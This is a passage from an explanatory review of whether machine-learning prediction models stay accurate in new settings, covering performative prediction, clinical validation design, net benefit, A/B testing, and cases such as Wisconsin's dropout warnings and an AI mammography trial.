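If one kind of patient is twice as common at the new hospital as at the old one, where doctors tested a quarter of such patients, each tested patient gets a weight of 2 × 4, or 8. Item B had the same weight, and the same instability arises here. Ulichney and Coston therefore use a doubly robust version. They model the loss for each kind of patient, average it over the new hospital's patients, and correct that average using the loss model's weighted errors on the tested patients.

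They tried this on intensive care records from the eICU dataset, using a prediction model trained at one hospital and three target hospitals whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. They kept the real patient characteristics but simulated the outcomes and the decisions to test patients, so that they would know the model's true loss. As the decision to test a patient depended more on age, their method's estimates stayed closest to the true loss on average at all three hospitals. Its lead was smaller when they also counted random error. By that measure, a method that corrected only for patient mix did about as well at one hospital, and one that corrected only for missing tests did about as well at another. At the third, the results were too noisy to rank the methods.

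They also used real results from laboratory tests such as troponin, a marker of heart damage. For BNP, a marker of heart strain, correcting only for missing tests gave a much lower estimate of the model's error at two of the hospitals than the combined method did. Nobody knows which estimate was closer to the truth, because the untested patients' results don't exist.

The method assumes that tested and untested patients with the same inputs have the same risk, and that this risk is the same at both hospitals. Neither assumption can be checked from the available data. The first looks doubtful for troponin, because doctors order the test partly based on symptoms, and the model's inputs were only demographics, admission details and type of unit. In simulations, every method became more biased as an unrecorded factor affecting both testing and outcomes grew stronger. Bias also increased when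 patients with the same inputs had different risks at the two hospitals. The method also needs every kind of patient at the new hospital to be present, and sometimes tested, at the old one.

### What a live test adds

An A/B test avoids most of these assumptions by collecting the missing outcomes. A shop that gives the new recommender to a random half of its users will see how they respond to items the old one never showed. Because the shop assigns users at random, the two groups are comparable.

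Live tests are noisy, though, and some of the noise is avoidable. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, observes that when both versions would show a user the same item, the user's response says nothing about which version is better, but the usual comparison of averages still includes it. Jeunen treats the whole test as one log from a mixture of the two policies. If a share $s$ of users gets the new policy $\pi$ and the rest get the old policy $\pi'$, each outcome receives the weight

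$$\frac{\pi(a \mid x) - \pi'(a \mid x)}{s\,\pi(a \mid x) + (1-s)\,\pi'(a \mid x)}$$

The weight is zero when both versions were equally likely to show the item. In the example with items A and B, an even split gives weights of −1.27 for A and 1.56 for B, far below 8. The expected estimate is the true difference of 3.5 points (9.0% minus 5.5%). With 1,000 displays in total, its typical error is about 1.2 points, versus 1.6 for the ordinary comparison. The method works even if each version always shows the same items to a given user, because the test itself supplies the randomness. Jeunen proves that, with the best choice of baseline, the method is never noisier than the ordinary comparison, and confirms the gains in simulations.

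Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, found a setting where estimates from logged data identified the better of two similar algorithms more reliably than an A/B test. In 10,000 simulated comparisons, A/B averages picked the worse algorithm 27.49% of the time, while inverse-propensity estimates from one algorithm's log did so 9.05% of the time. Each estimate from the log was noisier than an A/B average, but both log estimates came from the same users. If those users happened to click a lot, both estimates rose together, so the error largely cancelled in the comparison. An A/B test uses a separate group of users for each algorithm, so chance differences between the groups don't cancel in this way.

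This doesn't justify skipping live tests, because the simulation had exact probabilities for every choice and real logs often don't. Konishi and colleagues instead use the finding to improve A/B tests. They construct an algorithm midway between the two being tested, use shared data to estimate how each differs from it, and combine the estimates. On real video-recommendation data, this matched the error rate of existing methods with half as much test data.

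### Where a live result may not carry over

A live A/B test has a validation setting too, and reducing noise makes its result more precise only for the users and weeks tested. The OTTO experiment lasted two weeks at one shop, so it couldn't show whether customers would tire of the recommendations after six months or whether the same settings would suit a grocery shop.

The test result may not hold once everyone gets the new version, even on the same platform in the same week. The standard analysis assumes that one user's version doesn't affect another user's outcome. Suppose a booking site has 100 rooms left for a weekend and would fill them all with either version. The new version gets people to book sooner, so its users take 60 rooms and leave 40 for the others. The test shows 50% more bookings, but switching everyone to the new version would still fill only 100 rooms. The company could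 instead assign whole cities to each version, so users in different groups rarely compete for the same rooms. It would then compare perhaps a few dozen cities instead of millions of people, so it would need a much larger effect or a longer test to detect a difference.

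## What if acting on a prediction changes the outcome?

Suppose a hospital tests a model on its own past records, finds it accurate and starts using it on the same kinds of patients. The model flags 1,000 people, each with a 40% risk of a heart attack without treatment. Doctors give all of them a drug that halves the risk, so 200 have heart attacks instead of 400.

The model was right about what would have happened without the drug, but it now appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If a developer retrains it on the new records, it will predict a 20% risk for these patients. Doctors who only treat people with a predicted risk above 30% will then stop giving these patients the drug, and the number who have heart attacks will go back up to 400.

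When a hospital's use of a model changes patients' outcomes, the same inputs go with different outcomes than before, which is a conditional shift. Retraining on local outcomes is often a sensible response to conditional shift, but here it removes the information that made the model useful. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that had learned from a hospital's records that asthma patients were at lower risk than others, because doctors had been more likely to send them to intensive care, where better treatment protected them.

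The heart attack prediction is self-defeating, since acting on it makes it less likely to come true. Other predictions are self-fulfilling. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Ordinary theory assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution that results when people act on model $\theta$. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the cases that its own use produces:

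$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

Here $Z$ is a case, with its inputs and outcome. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its use produces would return the same model. A model can have either property without the other.

In an example adapted from the same paper, a bank lends to two equally large groups of borrowers. At a uniform interest rate, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safer group would default. The bank instead sets each group's rate according to its predicted risk. For each percentage point that a prediction is above 50%, the group's true risk rises by a quarter of a point, and for each point below 50%, it falls by the same amount.

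| Model | Predicted risk, risky group | Actual defaults, risky group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to past records | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model exaggerates the risk and still has the lowest error, because the exaggeration pushes the two groups further apart and makes their behaviour easier to predict. It is optimal only in terms of the bank's prediction error, and borrowers in the risky group default more often under it than under either of the other models.

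If the bank starts with the first model and keeps retraining, its predictions for the risky group go from 70% to 75%, 76.25% and 76.6%, and soon settle at 76.7%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by a given amount. The loss must curve upwards everywhere by at least $\gamma$, and $\beta$ limits how quickly its slope changes as the parameters or the data change. Under these conditions, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If any condition fails, retraining may never settle.

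The hospital with the 30% threshold violates the sensitivity condition. A prediction just above 30% leads to a 20% heart attack rate, and one just below it leads to a 40% rate, so no prediction is stable and retraining alternates between predicting 20% and 40%.

Even when retraining settles on a stable prediction, patients may be worse off. Suppose the doctors use no threshold and instead treat a percentage of the group equal to its predicted risk, so they treat 40% of patients when the prediction is 40%. Retraining then gives predictions of 32%, 33.6% and eventually 33.3%. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but the group has 333 heart attacks, compared with 200 if everyone received the drug.

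Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models are close together if the loss is strongly curved and the model changes the data only slightly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two models can otherwise be far apart, and develop methods for minimising performative risk directly.

A better target for the hospital is the risk patients would face if nobody used the model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) shows that, under its assumptions, developers can re-estimate this risk from data collected after deployment and get the same model back. That model would not minimise performative risk, and it would keep predicting 400 heart attacks while 200 occurred. The risk becomes harder to estimate once doctors treat everyone the model flags, because no new records show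 what happens to such patients without treatment. The hospital would then need older records, or a reliable estimate of the drug's effect from a trial.

### How a harmful model can pass validation

A self-fulfilling prediction can cause harm that monitoring fails to detect. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to reduce unnecessary radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

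Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and that the hospital previously treated all of them.

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors when everyone is treated | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Survivors when the model decides | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

In these invented figures, 20 more people die and the AUROC rises, because the model already ranked those patients lower. A calibration check would show a problem, since the model predicts 40% survival for people with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. Retraining would hide that problem, because the new model would predict 20% and be well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.71.

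van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC implies in a simplified setting with two kinds of patient and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one.

| Whom doctors treat once they use the model | Whom they treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
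| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

A hospital that withdraws a model because its AUROC has fallen may therefore be withdrawing a model that helps. The table can't be applied directly to most hospitals, because it assumes that nothing else changed and real hospitals rarely had such simple policies beforehand. But in simulations, the harmful cases occurred even with ordinary treatment effects, including effects that were similar in both kinds of patient.

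The paper also proves that a model calibrated both before and after deployment can't have improved treatment in this setting. Either doctors' decisions stayed the same, or they changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. The result applies to models that guide treatment for the outcome they predict. A model that helps a hospital plan staffing can stay calibrated and still be useful.

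van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which some doctors get access to the model and others don't, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes. They also criticise American and European regulators' guidance for focusing its monitoring on predictive performance.

### Feedback loops in recommenders

A recommender produces much of the data that its developers use to retrain it, so a chance difference in early clicks can persist. Suppose two songs are equally popular, and listeners click on each one half the times it is shown. A music service shows each song ten times, and by luck the first gets six clicks and the second gets four. If the service divides the next 1,000 displays in proportion to clicks, the first song gets 600 displays and about 300 clicks, and the second gets 400 displays and about 200 clicks. The first song keeps its 60% share although listeners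 like both equally. If the service instead always shows the song with more clicks, the second may never appear again.

Recommendations can also change what people like. In the simulation by Krauth and colleagues, the artificial users were programmed to grow fonder of topics they saw often. The simulation therefore shows how misleading an offline score can be if tastes change, but not how much real people's tastes change.

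An A/B test measures some of the effects of recommendations on users, but a short one may end before their tastes have changed much. If the service retrains one model on clicks from both groups, each version is also trained on clicks on the other's recommendations.

### Wisconsin's dropout predictions

Even an accurate prediction helps only if someone acts on it and the action works. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a large pilot study in which a randomly selected group of caseworkers could see a tool's suggestions of programmes for jobseekers, but largely ignored those suggestions.

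Wisconsin has used a Dropout Early Warning System since 2012. It uses more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 5 to 8, including test scores, family income and school size, to estimate the chance of finishing high school on time. It labels the pupil's dropout risk low, moderate or high. The state recommends that schools attend to high-risk pupils first but lets each school decide how to help them.

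*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 pupils with predictions from grade 8. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.80, somewhat below an earlier estimate of 0.86. About 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and just under 70% of those labelled high-risk.

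The researchers used a regression discontinuity to test whether the labels helped. Pupils just on either side of a cut-off have almost the same predicted risk but different labels, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is probably due to the label. A high-risk label rather than a moderate-risk one raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2.0 to 11.6), so the data are compatible with a substantial benefit or none. The estimate covers only pupils near the cut-off and is weak evidence about those at the greatest risk.

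The system's errors also differed by race. Among pupils with an 80% chance of graduating, the system predicted a chance of about 35% for white pupils and about 60% for non-white pupils. A school that ranked its pupils by score would have helped the white pupils first. Labelling pupils high risk might also harm them. In *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (The Markup, 2023), Kennise Perry, who went to school in Milwaukee, said that calling children high risk meant "you're not even giving them a chance".

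Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have chosen pupils just as well without individual scores. Graduation rates differ so much between schools that facts about the school and district identify a group equally suitable for help. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Individual scores were slightly more accurate, but that matters little if help works about equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. That assumption might not hold for tutoring, for instance, which might suit some pupils much better than others. The researchers also caution against applying the result to places such as New York City, whose social geography may be very different.

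*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The programme included both predictions and advising, so we can't tell from this figure how much the predictions contributed.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported reading. The AI sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result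 and before the next round or within two years. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

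AI-supported reading detected more cancers without lowering specificity, and an earlier analysis found that it cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. An accuracy score on old images could not have established these benefits in actual use.

The evidence that AI support reduces interval cancers is weaker than some reports suggest. ecancer describes a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI support was no more than 20% worse than standard reading, and AI support met that criterion.

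About two-thirds of the rise in sensitivity, the share of all recorded cancers that screening found, came from finding additional cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. With 93 interval cancers, like the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Finding these additional cancers early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and two years is too short to tell. Gommers and colleagues did find fewer large and aggressive interval cancers with AI, but they present those differences only descriptively.

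The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. AI software also changes, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the trial's version with a newer one on past Norwegian images. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the results for interval cancers were almost the same (44.5% and 45.0%). Because the comparison used old images, it can't show how radiologists would perform with the new version.

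*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes two other prospective studies. In one, replacing one of two radiologists with AI led to about the same number of detected cancers (a ratio of 1.04). In the other, in Korea, where one radiologist reads each image, AI support raised detection by 13.8%, compared with 29% in the Swedish trial. The review advises against using a pooled figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions, so a clinic should look at the study whose workflow is closest to its own.

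### Should institutions decide by prediction?

Wang and colleagues object to predictive optimization as a whole. They use the term for systems in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and an institution uses the prediction to decide what happens to that person. The breast-screening AI looks for cancers that are already present, so it doesn't fit this definition well, and its success doesn't refute their argument.

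They make seven objections:

- **Good predictions may lead to bad decisions.** A student may be likely to leave college because of a planned move to another city, and extra tutoring won't change that.
- **The recorded outcome may be a poor substitute for the real one.** Courts want to know about future crime, but their data record arrests, which also depend on where police patrol.
- **The training data rarely match the place of use.** Some courts use the Public Safety Assessment where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, which leads to excessive detention.
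- **Many social outcomes are hard to predict.** A formula with two inputs was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that had 137.
- **Technical fixes can't remove unequal performance between groups.** If two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated system generally can't have the same false-positive rate for both.
- **A fair appeals process is expensive.** It would use up much of the time that automation is supposed to save.
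- **People adapt to the system.** A proposal to allocate kidneys by predicted years of life after a transplant would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed earlier.

Wang and colleagues checked eight widely used or high-stakes systems against these objections and found at least partial evidence for all 56 pairings of system and objection. For some systems the evidence was thin, and for a life-insurance tool all of it was partial or circumstantial. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to justify any exception. They ask less of low-stakes uses such as travel advertising.

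The usual reply is that an institution has to decide somehow, so a model should be compared with the people or rules it would replace. Judges are inconsistent and can be biased, and they rarely state their goals precisely. Written rules can be crude, and agencies seldom test them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* calls this alternative to a model the "bureaucratic counterfactual", a term from Johnson and Zhang, who found that priority rules for housing vouchers reflected a loose mix of sometimes competing values. Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan helped write that paper, and their *Against Predictive Optimization* accepts that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative causes serious harm.

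This reply is convincing against anyone who rejects a model merely because it makes mistakes, but it doesn't show that a model is better than the existing process. In the Dane County bail trial, the tool alone made more errors than the judge about missed court dates and new violent crime. The existing process is also rarely the only alternative to a model. Wang and colleagues suggest simple published rules, lotteries among qualified applicants, and increasing the supply of whatever is scarce. In Wisconsin, for example, school-level data are a simpler option that might do as well.

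Keeping a person in charge doesn't solve the problem either. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) found in a college admissions experiment that reviewers' decisions did not systematically depend on which of two models' scores they saw. This eases the concern that an arbitrary choice of model decides who gets in, but the paper cautions that it doesn't show the reviewers were checking the models properly. Solove and Matsumi (2024) worry that when people and machines decide together, attention can shift to what the machine measures and away from moral questions.

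Developers who want to meet Wang and colleagues' burden of proof would do well to run a randomised comparison, which can show whether a model leads to better outcomes than current practice. A comparison can't answer all seven objections, however. If a court detains someone because of a mistake in their criminal record, that person still needs a way to correct the record, even if the tool makes fewer errors than judges on average.

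## How should a test of transfer be designed?

A randomised comparison is expensive, so a hospital or company first needs cheaper evidence that a system is likely to be accurate where it would be used. The designs below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Overfitting | Any difference between settings |
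| Later period at the same site | Changes since the model was built | Differences between places |
| One held-out site | Reliance on peculiarities of the development sites | How much accuracy varies between sites |
| Rotation of held-out sites | Variation among the available sites | Problems hidden by conditions that all the sites share |
| Independent external validation | Lost accuracy in a new population, and mistakes in the developers' own testing | Losses in other populations |
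| Silent live running | Live data that arrive late, incomplete or in another format | What happens once staff act on the predictions |

The order isn't strict, because testing on later patients at the original site can detect changes over time, while testing at a held-out site can't if its records come from the same years as the development data. Developers can combine the two designs by testing only on later patients at the held-out site.

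Rotation is also called internal-external cross-validation. With ten hospitals, developers build a model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have left out each hospital once. They usually then build the final model on all ten. The ten results come from ten slightly different models, so they test the method of building the model more than the final model. They also show how much accuracy varies between hospitals, which testing on a single held-out hospital can't.

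In each round, no step of model building should use the held-out hospital's data. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, held out each of five Dutch hospitals in turn and fitted their method for filling in missing values only on training patients from the other four. This avoids the kind of data leak that spoiled the civil-war studies. However, all five hospitals follow one national registry's data dictionary, so the rotation couldn't show how a model would perform at a hospital that records data differently.

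In silent live running, the system receives live data and stores its predictions, but staff don't see them. Mass General Brigham tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model this way. A silent run can reveal timing errors that are hard to see in old records. For example, a database may list a blood result under the time a nurse drew the sample, even though the laboratory reported it an hour later. Staff also can't change the outcomes by acting on predictions they haven't seen. The main drawback is the wait for outcomes, which may be days for sepsis but five years for a model of five-year cancer recurrence.

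### Steps in an external validation

Riley and colleagues first advise choosing test data that represent the people the model is meant for. UK Biobank, a large research cohort, enrolled only people aged 40 to 69, so a test on its data leaves a model's accuracy uncertain for anyone older or younger. To avoid leakage, researchers also shouldn't use readings taken during an operation to test a model meant for use before it.

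The researchers then use code to apply the unchanged model to every case, not by hand. If the developers specified what to do when a predictor is missing, the test should follow that rule. Most developers don't, so researchers may have to try several rules.

The test also needs enough people. A common rule of thumb is at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a calibration plot. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) calculates the number separately for each model. For the ISARIC 4C model, which predicts whether hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate, the desired precision required 347 patients for AUROC, 423 for the observed-to-expected ratio and 949 for the calibration slope. The calibration slope measures whether predictions are spread out by the right amount. The ideal slope is 1, and a slope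 below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low.

They also simulated repeated tests of a perfectly calibrated model. Chance alone made it look miscalibrated, especially in small samples.

| Patients in the test | Patients who deteriorated | Typical spread in observed risk at a given predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 percentage points |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 points |
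| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 points |

Researchers should plot calibration across the whole range of predictions, because summary figures can hide errors. Riley and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They tested it on 38,642 patients from the same trial that supplied its development data. The observed-to-expected ratio was 1.01, which looks almost perfect, but the calibration slope was 0.72, and the plot showed that predictions above 20% were too high. A cruder plot of ten equal-sized groups of patients would have largely missed this, because nine of the groups had average predictions below 20%.

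The error might not matter much in practice. Doctors would probably treat a patient with a 40% risk of death the same way as one with a 60% risk. The model was well calibrated for risks between 5% and 10%, where a decision is more likely to depend on the prediction.

Researchers should also report results for subgroups, such as each sex, ethnic group and region, which requires a larger sample. In a test of 949 people, a group that makes up a tenth of the population contributes about 95 people. In Riley and colleagues' simulations with 100 patients, the observed risk among those with a predicted risk below 5% could be anywhere from 0% to 30%, even though the predictions were correct.

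### Net benefit

Net benefit measures whether acting on a model's predictions would do more good than a simple policy such as treating everyone or treating no one. For $n$ people, of whom the model correctly flags $TP$ and wrongly flags $FP$ at a threshold $t$,

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The last fraction comes from the choice of threshold. Let $B$ be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ the harm of treating someone who doesn't. A doctor who treats at a risk of $t$ or more must consider the expected benefit and harm equal when the risk is exactly $t$. Then $tB = (1-t)H$, so $H/B = t/(1-t)$. A 10% threshold implies that missing one case is as bad as treating nine people unnecessarily.

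Van Calster and colleagues' test of ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, found a net benefit of 0.44 at a 10% threshold for advanced surgery (414/894 − 164/894 × 1/9). This is equivalent to operating on 44 women with cancer and none without it in every 100 women tested. Giving everyone advanced surgery has a net benefit of 0.43, and giving it to no one has a net benefit of 0.

The difference between net benefits of 0.44 and 0.43 is easier to judge as operations avoided. Compared with operating on everyone, using the model spares 296 women with benign tumours an operation but misses 20 cancers. If missing one cancer is counted as being as bad as nine unnecessary operations, the 20 missed cancers offset 180 of the 296 avoided operations, leaving a net gain of 116, or 13 per 100 women. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019)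 recommends expressing net benefit this way when the usual policy is to treat everyone.

A model's net benefit can change a great deal when it is used in a new setting. Suppose ADNEX's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in two places where cancer was rarer, and nobody adjusted the risks it predicted.

| Share with cancer | PPV | Net benefit of the model | Of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
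| 49% (the real test) | 72% | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 23% | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 3% | −0.03 | −0.10 |

The PPV falls sharply at 10% prevalence, but the model's advantage over the better simple policy grows from 0.01 to 0.06. Neither simple policy works well when the average risk is close to the threshold, so there is more to gain from telling patients apart. At 1% prevalence, using the model is worse than operating on no one.

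The threshold also depends on value judgments. Clinicians in different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40% for ADNEX. Researchers therefore usually plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of thresholds. ADNEX did better than both simple policies throughout that range. But at thresholds below 38%, a breast cancer recurrence model that Riley and colleagues tested was no better than treating everyone.

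Net benefit is calculated as if doctors followed the threshold exactly. It can rule out a model that would be harmful even then, but measuring the effect on real decisions still requires a trial.

### Why an average is not enough

Suppose researchers test a model at ten hospitals and find a mean AUROC of 0.75. The standard error of the mean is about 0.01, and the true AUROC varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.04. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 0.73 to 0.77, which looks reassuringly narrow. But an eleventh hospital needs to know the range for a single new site, called a prediction interval. If $\hat\mu$ is the mean, $SE$ its standard error and $\tau$ the standard deviation between sites, the interval is

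$$\hat\mu \pm c\sqrt{SE^2 + \tau^2}$$

With ten sites, $c$ is about 2.31, larger than the usual 1.96 because ten sites give only a rough estimate of $\tau$. The interval is therefore 0.75 ± 0.095, or about 0.655 to 0.845. Testing at hundreds more hospitals would make $SE$ almost zero, but the interval would still run from about 0.67 to 0.83 because the hospitals differ.

The meta-analysis *Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.794, with a confidence interval of 0.751 to 0.832 and a much wider prediction interval of 0.512 to 0.934. The pool mixes different models, so the width of the prediction interval does not measure how much a single model's performance varies.

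In *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (2025), Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues measured how much individual models' AUROC varied between settings, using 1,603 external validations of 469 cardiovascular models. The standard deviation between settings averaged 0.055. Even with a standard deviation of 0.05, the AUROC in a new setting could be 0.1 above or below the model's average, no matter how many times researchers had already validated the model.

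The 2024 preprint *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* gives the example of CRUSADE, a model that predicts major bleeding in heart patients. Its AUROC was 0.82 in the first external validation, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.87, and ranged from 0.51 to 0.81 in eight later ones. The average of all nine was 0.69, with a prediction interval from 0.50 (no better than chance) to 0.89 (very good).

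Half of the 469 models had only one external validation, and a single validation gives no information about variation between settings. Standard methods then treat the variation as zero, so their intervals are far too narrow. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest using the typical value from other models, 0.055. When they tested this on held-out validations, the 95% intervals contained the next result close to 95% of the time.

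For CRUSADE, the borrowed value would have widened the first interval to roughly 0.70 to 0.94. Five of the eight later results were still below that range, because CRUSADE's results varied more than those of most models. The method gives reasonable intervals across many models but can't identify an unusually unstable one from a single test.

These estimates come from published cardiovascular models and cover only AUROC, not calibration. Still, they strengthen the case for testing a model locally before adopting it, which van Leeuwen and colleagues also recommend.

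### Does passing an external test show generality?

A prediction interval assumes that the next hospital is a random draw. Staff who know how their hospital differs from those already tested can often improve on that assumption. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied patients at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They built models of five-year recurrence at each hospital and tested them at the others.

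The results for patients at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore who had surgery without chemotherapy show how misleading a successful validation can be. The last column gives the average gap between predicted and observed risk.

| Hospital | Alive without recurrence after five years | Error of the Johns Hopkins models |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | 22% | (built here) |
| Yokohama | 24% | Under 10 points |
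| Rotterdam | 25% | Under 10 points |
| Graz | 62% | Nearly 35 points |

A developer who had tested the models only in Rotterdam and Yokohama could have reported success on two other continents, even though the models were badly wrong in Graz.

Across all pairs of hospitals, calibration was worse when the patients and outcomes were less alike (a rank correlation of 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy). The difference in recurrence rates alone predicted calibration about as well or better, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.74. That relationship is partly arithmetic, because if recurrence is 40 points less common in Graz than in Baltimore, a model that reproduces Baltimore's average will be about 40 points too high in Graz. The pairs also reuse the same few hospitals, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would. Still, the study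 clearly shows that a model can pass one or two validations and be poorly calibrated elsewhere.

Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that a hospital choosing among published models should prefer one from a place with similar outcomes. In the surgery-only groups, the model from the most similar hospital always had the lowest or second-lowest calibration error. But similarity wasn't enough to make a model useful. The Graz model was well calibrated at the Cleveland Clinic, but it gave nearly everyone a risk between 20% and 45%, and using it had about the same net benefit as treating everyone.

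They also tried to make models more general by giving extra weight to training patients whose risks were underrepresented compared with a published meta-analysis. This weighting improved average calibration for seven of the ten training groups and hardly changed how well the models ranked patients.

A failed external validation can mislead, because a model may do worse only because the new patients differ from the development group. Azizmalayeri and colleagues predicted death within 30 days of a heart-valve procedure, using 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals. They measured error with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). At four hospitals, the model did worse than in internal validation. When they reweighted the patients to resemble the development group, the gap shrank or disappeared at three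 of the four. The results at those three hospitals therefore gave the original developers little reason to doubt the model for their own patients. At the fourth, the gap remained, which suggests that similar patients there had different outcomes or that the model was less reliable than it had seemed.

The team also scored how unusual each patient was. They trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and then reconstructs it, on patients from the development hospitals. It reconstructs unfamiliar kinds of patients less accurately, so a larger error indicates a more unusual patient. The Brier score was markedly worse for unusual patients at every hospital. At one hospital, it worsened sharply only in the most unusual tenth of patients.

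The team suggests withholding predictions for such patients if there are few of them, and adapting the model if there are many. But a group can have a worse Brier score because more of its patients die, even if its predictions are equally well calibrated. If 3% of a group die, predicting a 3% risk for everyone gives a score of 0.029. If 6% die, predicting 6% for everyone gives 0.056. Unusual patients may just be sicker, so a hospital should check calibration and net benefit in this group before withholding predictions.

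Both studies support choosing test sites that differ. Testing a model at three hospitals with different outcome rates, equipment and kinds of patient can reveal more about its limits than testing it at ten that closely resemble the one where it was built.

### WILDS and shared test sites

Machine-learning researchers have also built public benchmarks around held-out settings. The best-known early one, WILDS, published by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues in 2021, has ten datasets divided by real differences such as hospital, camera location or country. In one, models detect tumours in images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. Researchers train the models on three hospitals, use the fourth to choose model settings and test on the fifth. Standard models were 93.2% accurate on new images from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Testing only at the fourth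 hospital would have shown a loss of about 8 percentage points instead of 23.

WILDS is still useful for comparing training methods under identical conditions, but a good score on it is now weak evidence that a new model transfers. Its test images have been public for years, so large collections of online training data may include them. Researchers who try many methods on the same test hospital also gradually tailor their choices to it.

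### Reporting standards and European law

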